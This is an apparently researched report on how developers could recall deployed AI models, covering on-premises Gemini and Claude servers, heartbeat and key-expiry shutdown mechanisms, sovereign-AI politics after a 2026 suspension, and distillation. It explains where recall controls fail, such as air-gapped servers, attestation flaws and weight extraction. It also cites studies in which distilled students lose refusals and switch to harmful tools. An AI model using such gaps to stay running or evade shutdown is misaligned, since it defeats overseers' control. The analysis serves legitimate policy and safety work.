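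### Gemini in customers' buildings

Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud software outside Google's data centres. In April 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that Gemini would be available on it. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes a connected version and an air-gapped version. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software over the internet. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside connection.

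For the connected version, Google Cloud specifies a single Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The customer buys the server and gives Google its identification numbers, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The customer's staff then send requests to the server over the local network. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says this lets customers keep all their data on their premises.

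The 2026 announcements name models from Gemini's Flash line, which Google builds for speed and low cost. Sambi says the latest Flash models became available in preview to connected customers in April. Lagonsin (2026) reported on October 30, in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, that Gemini 3.5 Flash had become generally available on the air-gapped version. Google's hosted service had offered that model since May. The delay helps safety because Google can learn about a model's flaws from hosted users before installing it somewhere harder to reach.

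Since April 2026, customers have also been able to get Gemini through Cirrascale, a San Diego cloud company, in connected or air-gapped form (Cirrascale, 2026). In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the smallest installation is one Dell server with eight Nvidia chips. Either Cirrascale or the customer can own the server, and it can be in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's. Driggers said the product was entering preview and would be generally available in June or July.

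According to Driggers, Google's own private installations require a much larger commitment, so a one-server minimum opens the market to more banks, laboratories and organisations in countries where Google has no data centre. A recall might therefore have to cover many small sites instead of a few large ones.

Cirrascale advertises that models run "fully within your control". That may fairly describe where the customer's data goes, but the customer cannot extract or inspect the weights. Google's guide to the single Dell server says it needs a constant internet connection, but Driggers says Cirrascale's server can run fully disconnected. The disconnected server must therefore use some other arrangement, which neither the guide nor Driggers describes.

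Google had few direct competitors when it announced the product. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support installing their latest models on customers' premises. Claude Gov was already an exception for national security customers. OpenAI says it deploys only in the cloud, even for the Department of War. Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have been more willing to license models for customers' own servers. Google's air-gapped platform also runs some of Mistral's open models, which cannot be recalled anyway. Driggers expects other leading developers to follow Google soon.

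### How a machine can run weights its owner cannot read

If a bank keeps one of these servers in its basement, its administrators can copy the disks, change the software around the model and open the case. The developer therefore needs a way to keep the weights from people with physical access to the machine. Engineers try to do this with confidential computing, which uses chips that keep data encrypted in memory even while the machine is processing it. Cisco, which sells servers with this feature, says the feature isolates data even from system administrators.

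A full system of this kind works in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. The bank can copy it, but the copies are useless without the key.
2. When the server starts, a chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it is loading. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters that software. The chip signs it using a secret that the manufacturer built in, and a checking service compares it with the fingerprint of the approved software. Engineers call this remote attestation.
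3. If the fingerprints match, a key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can read.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins answering requests. Most of the computation happens on the graphics chips, so they need the same protection and have to pass the same kind of check.
5. When the power goes off, the memory loses its contents. If an encrypted file remains on disk, the machine needs the key again before it can use it.

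Google's documents confirm only part of this sequence. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says the connected version protects the weights in use with confidential virtual machines (sealed-off software computers) and remote attestation based on Intel's SGX. The technical guide describes the attestation but does not mention decryption keys. Fortanix, a security company, sells software that checks both kinds of chip and manages keys, so the missing steps are commercially available, though Google may carry them out differently.

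Driggers says Gemini exists only in volatile memory on Cirrascale's server and is gone as soon as the power is off. If nothing remains on the disks, a disconnected customer would lose the model in a power cut and need someone to reload it, which Google or Cirrascale could refuse to do. But if the server can restart on its own, it must keep an encrypted copy and a means of unlocking it on site. Driggers did not say which is the case, though the answer largely determines whether cutting the power helps with a recall.

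### Ways to stop an installed model

The connected version already has a mechanism that could be used to recall the model. Its attestation service regularly exchanges a signal with Google, called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines running Gemini shut down until it resumes. The customer can't keep the model running by unplugging the network cable, because that also stops the heartbeat.

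Google describes this as a security check and does not say it would use the check to withdraw a model. But Google runs the check and knows which server belongs to which customer, so it could presumably stop approving one server or all of them. The models on those servers would then stop running after about half an hour.

The heartbeat also cuts customers off from the model whenever their connection fails for more than half an hour. A hospital or factory that bought a local server for reliability might find that hard to accept.

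The other possible mechanisms have less support in the documents:

| Way to stop the model | Connected version | Air-gapped version |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the heartbeat | Google documents the automatic shutdown, but not its use for recall | Impossible without a connection |
| Refuse or expire the decryption key | Possible in principle; Google's guide does not mention keys | Possible only if the key must come from outside or has a built-in expiry date |
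| Let the licence lapse | Possible in principle; the guide describes no automatic expiry | Google's terms require deletion when service ends; an automatic expiry is only a possibility |
| Require an update | Google manages the software, so it could probably replace the model | Somebody has to bring the update to the site, and the customer has to let them in |

A developer can use a key to recall a model in two ways. It can refuse to issue the key the next time the machine starts, which does not affect a model that is already running. Or it can issue a key that expires, and program the protected software to erase the weights unless a new key arrives. The second method would work on a running model, but only if the software enforces the expiry.

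Google's contract gives it some rights over its models that it may lack the technical means to enforce. The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed in April 2026, allow customers to use Google's generative models only as a service and prohibit them from downloading any part of the models. When service ends, customers must delete the models from every system they can access. Google can suspend customers that breach their security duties, or that it suspects of reverse engineering the models or using their outputs to build a similar model.

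Those grounds for suspension all concern the customer's behaviour, so none would apply if Google discovered that Gemini itself was dangerous but the customer had done nothing wrong. Google can suspend features still in preview at any time without notice. Its main agreement with a customer might also contain wider rights, but a developer that wants to be able to recall finished models for safety would do better to include that right explicitly in the terms.

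Where the service lets a customer turn off or modify the safety filters, the terms also make the customer responsible for the results of doing so. Such a customer could undo a milder correction like the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5. Google might then have to withdraw the whole model to do what a new filter would do on Google's own servers.

Another weakness of both versions is that Google sees little of how customers use the model, because the requests stay in the customer's building. Google would probably learn of a flaw or an attack from its hosted users or from the customer, and until then, being able to stop the server within half an hour doesn't help.

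### Machines that stay disconnected

Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* says Google cannot remotely access or shut down what customers run on the air-gapped version, which it designed to stay permanently disconnected. Google has a commercial reason to stress this because it sells to governments and companies that fear losing service. The claim is still credible, but it does not rule out an expiry date that Google set before delivery.

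Attestation can still work on an isolated network. Fortanix says its software can check machines locally at air-gapped sites, using trust information loaded in advance. A local check can confirm that the server is running approved software, but it will keep approving that software even if the developer later withdraws its approval. If the key is also on site, the developer can no longer withhold it.

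An expiry date avoids that problem because the developer sets it in advance and the model stops unless somebody renews the licence. A flawed model can keep running until its licence expires, so the delay depends on when the developer discovers the flaw. If discovery is equally likely at any point in a 30-day licence, the model will run for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. With a 90-day licence, the average is 45 days.

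If the remaining harm would build up evenly over 100 days, the 30-day licence would prevent 85% of it on average, and the 90-day licence 55%. The 90-day licence barely passes the 50% threshold from the earlier calculation, and only if the developer is certain to refuse renewal and nobody has a substitute. A single sudden attack could do all its harm before either licence ran out.

Shorter licences would make recall more effective, but they would require more frequent visits and create more chances for a missed renewal to stop the model when the customer needs it. The machine also needs a clock that its owner cannot adjust. A connected server can compare its clock with the developer's, but an isolated server has to rely on protected hardware at the site.

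Required updates are an even weaker means of recall. Google's terms require the customer to install each new software release within 30 days of notice when Google does not operate the air-gapped installation, as when an outside company runs the infrastructure. This rule does not apply to Gemini because, under the same terms, Google offers its generative models only in installations that it operates.

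Google's most practical way to recall a model from an air-gapped site may therefore be through its operators. If they work on the premises, Google could tell them by phone to stop the model. But the customer controls the building and could refuse them entry or tell them to leave the model on. It is also unclear how the rule about operation applies to Cirrascale's server, which Driggers describes as "completely outside of Google".

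A customer can update a disconnected server from Cirrascale by briefly connecting it to Google over a private line. If the customer never allows a connection, Cirrascale will take the server away, erase it and deliver another with the new model. This swap would remove a flawed model completely, but a customer that considered the recall unjustified could refuse to give up the server and keep using the old model.

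Google also plans an intermediate arrangement for Europe and elsewhere, where governments and companies want more local control. It intends to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, which a local partner operates, but has given no launch date. According to 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, the partner could block updates and could keep the system running for up to 12 months after losing contact with Google. Google Cloud says incoming and outgoing data must pass through a checkpoint where the partner reviews and approves it.

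Twelve months is far too long for an emergency recall, even if the system stops working at the end of that period. Customers or the partner can also hold encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure, but these protect the customer's data from Google. To withdraw its weights, Google would need a separate key that it controls.

### When the hardware protection fails

All these mechanisms assume that the customer cannot get the weights out of protected memory. Researchers have published many vulnerabilities in the technologies behind confidential computing, including Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV. Google's guide names SGX as the technology for attestation. Some attacks on older versions of SEV required physical access to the machine. Such attacks are a greater concern here than in a developer's data centre, because the customer may have the server to itself for years.

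Failures in attestation, a machine's report about its own software, are particularly serious because they can lead the developer to send a key to a machine that only appears to be sealed. Manufacturers fix known flaws, and a developer can refuse to approve connected machines that lack the fix. But an air-gapped machine stays vulnerable until someone brings the fix to the site, so disconnection weakens the protection of the weights as well as the ability to recall them.

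Driggers says Cirrascale's server shuts down and records a marker if someone tampers with it, and must then be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. That would deter casual attempts, and a returned server would alert the companies. But he was promoting the product and gave no test results, and the feature works only if the server detects the tampering.

The protection still has some value despite these published failures. Extracting weights from a sealed server is much harder than copying an unprotected file, and most banks and hospitals have no reason to try. A hostile intelligence service would have the motive and the skills, and a stolen server or a bribed employee could give it access. Since one extracted copy is enough, adding more sites increases the risk even if each is fairly secure.

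If someone extracted the weights, expiring keys and withheld heartbeats would still stop the sealed servers, but not the extracted copy. Google's terms require customers to limit physical access to the machines and report security breaches promptly, but a customer that deliberately broke the protection would have no reason to report it.

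## National demands for locally controlled models

A bank that installs a sealed server on its premises mostly wants to keep its data private. Governments have begun to also want assurance that nobody abroad can switch the model off. According to the consultancy APCO, French debate about digital sovereignty focused for years on who could read the country's data. A National Assembly report was the first French parliamentary text to address whether a foreign government could turn a service off, and it cited the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Politicians and vendors use the term "sovereign AI" for measures that address either concern, although many products that keep data private do nothing to keep a model available.

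### Five things "sovereign AI" can mean

Broadly, sovereign AI is AI whose models, computers and data a state or its own companies control. India's IT ministry, quoted by Lawfare, defines it as a nation's ability to develop and manage AI independently, so that it controls its data, protects privacy and meets local needs. France and Germany's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), published five days after the shutdown, puts more stress on having the final say over one's own activities. In practice, governments settle for one or more of five arrangements:

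| What is local | Example | Can a foreign developer still recall the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The data | OpenAI's data residency in Europe and Asia | Yes |
| The computers | National data centres in OpenAI's Stargate project | Yes, if the developer or its cloud partner runs them |
| The staff who run a foreign model | OpenAI for Germany | Probably only if the local operator cooperates |
| The weights | OpenAI's open-weight models on Saudi servers | No |
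| The training | Soofi S, a German model | No foreign developer is involved |

Keeping data in the country changes where a provider stores and processes requests, but not who holds the weights. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey, describes a Microsoft service that lets customers hold their own encryption keys. Customers can use the keys to make their data unreadable to Microsoft, but not to keep the service running. Microsoft and AWS have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that the companies remain exposed to US law. Such a promise would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a court challenge would have come too late.

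*Dependence Day?* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, says that hosting an American service on French soil would not stop somebody from switching it off, though it might give France leverage in negotiations with Washington.

Local staff make more difference to a developer's power to withdraw a model. In France, S3NS, which is mostly owned by the French company Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu runs one built on Microsoft's. If a frontier model ran on such a cloud, its developer would need the operator's help to withdraw it, and the French government might tell the operator to refuse. OpenAI for Germany, which OpenAI announced with SAP and Microsoft for launch in 2026, follows a similar plan. It is meant to serve public employees through Delos Cloud, SAP's platform for government, which uses Microsoft's Azure.

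Once a country holds usable weights, the developer can no longer recall them. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership* reports that HUMAIN, a company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, worked with the chip company Groq to run two of OpenAI's open-weight models inside the kingdom. OpenAI had already given up the power to recall these models when it published their weights, so the Saudi installation did not reduce its control any further.

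Training a model at home can move the power of recall without removing it. If a French developer kept its model's weights private, France could order a recall, and a Finnish hospital using the model would still depend on a foreign government. Soofi S avoids this problem because, as *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) reports, the German consortium that built it published the weights. Training it still required American hardware, and Deutsche Telekom (2025) set aside about 130 Nvidia systems containing more than 1,000 chips. The US government cannot disable a finished open model by restricting chips, but it can delay the next one. US controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

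France and Germany would let strength in one aspect of sovereignty compensate for weakness in another. This is a sensible way to compare products in general, but it works badly for recall because excellent data protection does not help a hospital whose model has stopped working.

### Reactions to the June shutdown

The European Commission had presented a package of laws on technological sovereignty nine days before the shutdown. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed such sovereignty, and added that security measures should not discriminate against partners.

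Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Jordan Bardella, a French member who leads the far-right National Rally, called for faster support for Mistral, as Rennolds reports in *'Wake-up call'*. In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model when it became unavailable. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence.

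Austria's government published a letter urging the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to explore hosting Anthropic inside the bloc, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). If this meant only European data centres, the French Council's objection would apply. Moving the company itself out of reach of US law would be far harder, since its staff, investors and existing weights are largely American.

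The French Council described the shutdown as one in a series of cut-offs. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the US sanctioned him. The Council expects AI to become a scarce resource that a few actors control. It also believes large technology companies promote fears of catastrophe to justify keeping the best models, and the revenue, to themselves.

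That suspicion has some basis, because the public evidence of danger in June was thin and custody of the weights is profitable. But a company can profit from a necessary restriction. The Council also describes the suspension as applying to users outside the United States, but Americans lost access to the models too.

Outside Europe, this concern predated the shutdown. Sovereign AI and a possible coalition of "middle powers" were prominent topics at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India nevertheless joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and manufacturing, at the same summit. It evidently thought it could reduce its dependence on the United States while also getting better terms from it.

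### Whether the order was aimed at Europe

In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejects the idea that Washington used a kill switch against Europe. He starts from reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. Officials then needed a legal tool that would work immediately. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, and no American agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. Export controls were available, but they govern what foreigners receive, which on his account is why the order singled out foreigners.

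Christakis also points out that Europe has long asked governments to restrict dangerous AI, and might have acted on a similar warning itself. He still criticizes how Washington did it. The rule was based on nationality, so it cut off a French expert defending a hospital but not American criminals, and Washington neither consulted nor notified its allies.

Christakis's explanation of the June 12 order is convincing, but the way officials restored access complicates it. From June 26, they let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but not foreign ones. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the EU's delay at three months. Even if Christakis is entirely right about the motive, there is still a case for reducing dependence, because a hospital that loses a model faces the same disruption whether or not anyone meant to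 harm it.

### What governments and companies signed

Public plans are much larger than the commitments behind them. The Commission's package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but when Nolan reported on it, the Commission had not confirmed the financing. The package would require only about 10% of public cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called it "very feeble". The Franco-German paper is not legally binding and commits neither country to any spending.

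Some governments have paid for models. India's $1.1 billion AI programme backs a 105-billion-parameter model from the company Sarvam, though Sacra's investor report *$100B sovereign AI boom* notes that Indian government platforms still run on AWS. Indonesia developed its Sahabat-AI with help from Google Cloud, Nvidia and the Chinese company Alibaba.

More often, countries have signed agreements with American suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 OpenAI for Countries projects by June 2026. About half involved Stargate data centres, and six were only about education. OpenAI offers its partners adapted, locally hosted access and says it is not trying to help them own their models. It can also pull back from building data centres, and has shelved its Stargate project in Britain. Nvidia has helped set up AI data centres in 25 countries and reportedly gets about $30 billion, or 14% of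 its revenue, from sovereign AI. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic in October concerned safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*).

The most important agreement for recall came on December 2, 2026, when Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. OpenAI's models are becoming available the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The customer provides space, electricity and cooling. AWS installs the chips and runs the system, and the customer's staff use Claude through Bedrock, as they would in Amazon's cloud.

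KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German analysis, concludes that a customer running Claude on-premises could not carry on if its suppliers no longer wanted to serve it, or if an export ban stopped them. AWS says its hardware prevents anyone, including AWS, from accessing customers' data, though KIberblick found no independent check of this. Customers can also agree with AWS on the nationality and security clearance of the staff who run the system. But AWS and Anthropic decide which models to offer in each country, and access to the Fable models varies. Neither company describes a way to run the system without any network connection.

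For a developer worried about safety, this is a fairly good arrangement. Anthropic would need AWS to act, as it does for Bedrock elsewhere, but AWS runs the machines and can presumably stop a model without being able to read prompts. Anthropic can also withhold its strongest models from some countries. Amazon names a Turkish bank, a Brazilian legal technology company and the oil company Petrobras as interested customers. They cite confidentiality and rules about where data must stay, and the product may be all they need for those purposes.

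### Companies that do not want to buy local

Many European companies care less about a cut-off than their politicians do. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets. But 43% said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run it. CUDO sells computing power, so it has an interest in the subject, and organisations that say instability is pushing them towards local suppliers may not pay for them.

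Purchases are better evidence of demand. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Thales and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica signed agreements with Google Cloud in May for sovereign clouds in Germany and Spain. SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Advocates of buying European reply that paying more now would give local suppliers the scale to compete later. That might work for ordinary cloud services, but it is less certain for frontier models, where a European developer would have to catch up with companies that are improving quickly.

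Siemens and Renault spread the risk by using American, Chinese and European models. This fits the Franco-German paper's advice to use several suppliers and plan how to leave each one. Using several suppliers protects a company from one developer's decision, but if all its best models are American, the US government could still withdraw them all at once.

### Ways to share the power

A recall prevents more harm if someone can order it quickly, on secret evidence and without waiting for an appeal, but these same features alarm people who depend on the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating access to frontier AI as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington with little say. Shevlane wanted governments or independent bodies to set the terms of access, but in June foreigners feared the government that was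 setting them.

Governments could share control through a treaty that requires several of them to agree before a developer withdraws a model from all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each government would act on a real danger 80% of the time and on a false alarm 10% of the time, and that their judgments are independent.

| Who can order a recall | Acts on a real danger | Acts on a false alarm |
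|---|---|---|
| One government | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two governments | 96% | 19% |
| Two governments, only together | 64% | 1% |
| Any two of three governments | 90% | 3% |

Requiring two governments to agree nearly eliminates unnecessary recalls but misses more real dangers. A two-out-of-three vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than one government deciding alone. That advantage would shrink if all three relied on the same American intelligence, and voting takes time. The bigger difficulty is that the United States would have to give up acting alone in what it considered a national security emergency, against a company on its own territory. Any government would probably insist on an exception broad enough to cover a case like June's. Lagodinsky's proposal to pool computing power is more promising here, because if partners own the machines together from the start, no one has to surrender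 control of them later.

**Advance notice.** Christakis criticises Washington for not warning its allies. Notice would let hospitals and banks switch to another model, but attackers would also learn how long they had left. If the harm a recall could prevent would otherwise build up evenly over 100 days, three days' notice would allow only 3% of it, but a single attack could do all its harm in those three days. Governments could warn one another confidentially, though the warning would be of limited use if allies could not pass it on to their hospitals. In June, no attack was known to be under way, so notice would have added little risk, and Washington had hours to call London and Brussels.

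Software buyers sometimes use escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a program's source code and releases it if the supplier goes out of business. A developer could deposit encrypted weights in the same way, which would settle who gets them if the company closed. It is harder to set release conditions that protect customers against a foreign government. If a government-ordered shutdown triggers the release, customers receive the weights just when somebody has decided that the model is too dangerous to use. If the agreement excludes safety recalls, someone has to judge whether a recall is really about safety, which Anthropic and the administration could not agree on in June. The United States could also forbid the developer to send the weights abroad. The deposit would also be another copy that thieves could try to steal.

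Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-source AI as a way for countries to keep their options open without giving up the best foreign models. KIberblick likewise argues that customers who need to keep operating without their supplier's consent have to use open models. But if a hospital's copy of an open model cannot be recalled, neither can an attacker's. An open model good enough to replace a recalled one in dangerous work would undermine the recall, as Kimi K2.7 did for the behaviour in Amazon's report, while a weaker one would leave its users dependent on the hosted model.

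This objection has less force for ordinary work. A hospital can keep a modest open model to summarise patients' notes if its hosted model disappears, and attackers gain little from that. This fallback also makes recall easier to justify, because fewer harmless users suffer. It doesn't work for cyber defence, because an open model that could find vulnerabilities for defenders to repair could also find them for attackers to exploit. Allied defenders will therefore still need hosted models that another government can withdraw, and they have the most to gain from agreeing in advance who would keep access during a recall.

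## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

The open models that some governments want as a fallback may have gained part of their ability from the hosted models they would replace. Even if a developer keeps its weights private, a competitor can train another model on the hosted model's outputs. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model learns to produce outputs similar to those of a capable "teacher" model. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. When a competitor distills a model through a hosted service, the developer can later withdraw the teacher, but it can't withdraw the student.

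### Learning from probabilities and from text

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The nurse picked up the", it might give "phone" 60% and "chart" 30%, and divide the rest among thousands of others. In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns from all these probabilities at once. For a language model, training adjusts the student's weights to lower this loss, or measure of error:

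L = −(1 − α) log q(w*) − α Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token w, and w* is the actual next token in the training text. The sum is over the whole vocabulary. The first term falls as the student gets better at predicting the text, and the second falls as its probabilities approach the teacher's. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

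A student model can learn even from the small probabilities in its teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student to read handwritten digits without showing it any 3s, but the teacher's probabilities still indicated which of the other digits looked a little like a 3. After the researchers corrected how readily the student guessed "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test.

Hosted services usually return text without the full probabilities, so outsiders have to distil from text alone, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains. The loss becomes −log q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote and q(w) is the probability the student gave it. If the teacher picks tokens in proportion to its probabilities, this loss equals the teacher-matching sum on average, but each answer is only one draw. From one answer, the student learns that the nurse picked up the phone,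 but it needs many more to learn that "chart" was half as likely as "phone".

A student model can pick up the teacher model's knowledge of the subjects in the prompts, its way of breaking a problem into steps, and its phrasing. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude. Unlike in a theft of the weights, the weights never leave the developer's servers. The student learns little about abilities that the prompts do not draw out.

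### How much ability a student gains

Early experiments suggested that this kind of copying was superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data covered the task closely.

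Student models gained much more once teacher models began writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. A student model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, while R1 solved 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers over more than 10,000 steps, the model solved only 47.0%.

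In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on 59,000 questions, then kept just 1,000 examples, chosen to be difficult, varied and well formed. Training an open 32-billion-parameter model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on the same exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, only one more problem out of 30 than the 50.0% from training on 1,000. The open model had probably learned most of the mathematics in its original training, and the examples taught it to use what it knew. A weaker model would presumably have gained less.

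DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and could use all of its reasoning, while customers of a hosted model often see only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports Anthropic's test of how this difference affects a student model. A student that learned from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one that learned from summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points but left it quite capable.

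Gains also vary by task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning from commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised it to 3.43%. The reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH benchmark, where the model scored 12% to 16% with it and 11% with answers alone. The GSM8K starting score below 1% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format before this training, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

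The most capable model is not always the best teacher. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with under a billion parameters gained 18.7 points at writing summaries from a teacher that reasoned step by step, but nothing measurable from another teacher of the same size. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that students improved on most tasks but sometimes got worse at certain logic puzzles. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that teachers smaller or less trained than the student can help it, given the right α, but this method requires the teacher's probabilities. This makes distillation harder to do well, but it also means that competitors still have other useful teachers after the strongest model is withdrawn.

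### Whether safeguards pass to the student

Anthropic argues that distilled models have dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. This is necessarily true of safeguards that run outside the model. The classifiers that screen Fable 5's requests, for example, run on servers that Anthropic or its partners operate, so they cannot screen requests to a distilled model running elsewhere. A distilled model could in principle learn to refuse requests, however, because refusals are part of the original model's own behaviour.

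Experiments on small models suggest that students don't reliably learn refusals. In *DART* (2026), a student acquired its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Teaching refusals directly can also make students less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but its small weaknesses became notable failures in the students.

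The results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that a distilled model leaked private information in 49.7% of cases under one kind of attack, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. But the distilled model also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%.

A teacher's bad tendencies can also persist in its students. *Imprinting* (2026) compares students of an ordinary teacher with students of one that researchers had made more accepting of harm. The two groups still differed when the researchers filtered the training data, rewrote the answers, and gave the students further safety training. In a test where an agent's safe tool kept failing, students of the harm-accepting teacher switched to a harmful tool more often than students of a harm-avoiding one.

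A company that distils a frontier model can add its own safety training and filters, so the student model is not necessarily unsafe. But the original developer cannot control whether the company does this, and cannot repair the student model if someone finds a jailbreak.

### What providers say they observed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Gemini over 100,000 requests.

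Anthropic then described a larger campaign in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* says Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. They allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* lists the abilities they allegedly targeted.

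| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

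Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies' observations. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

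On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

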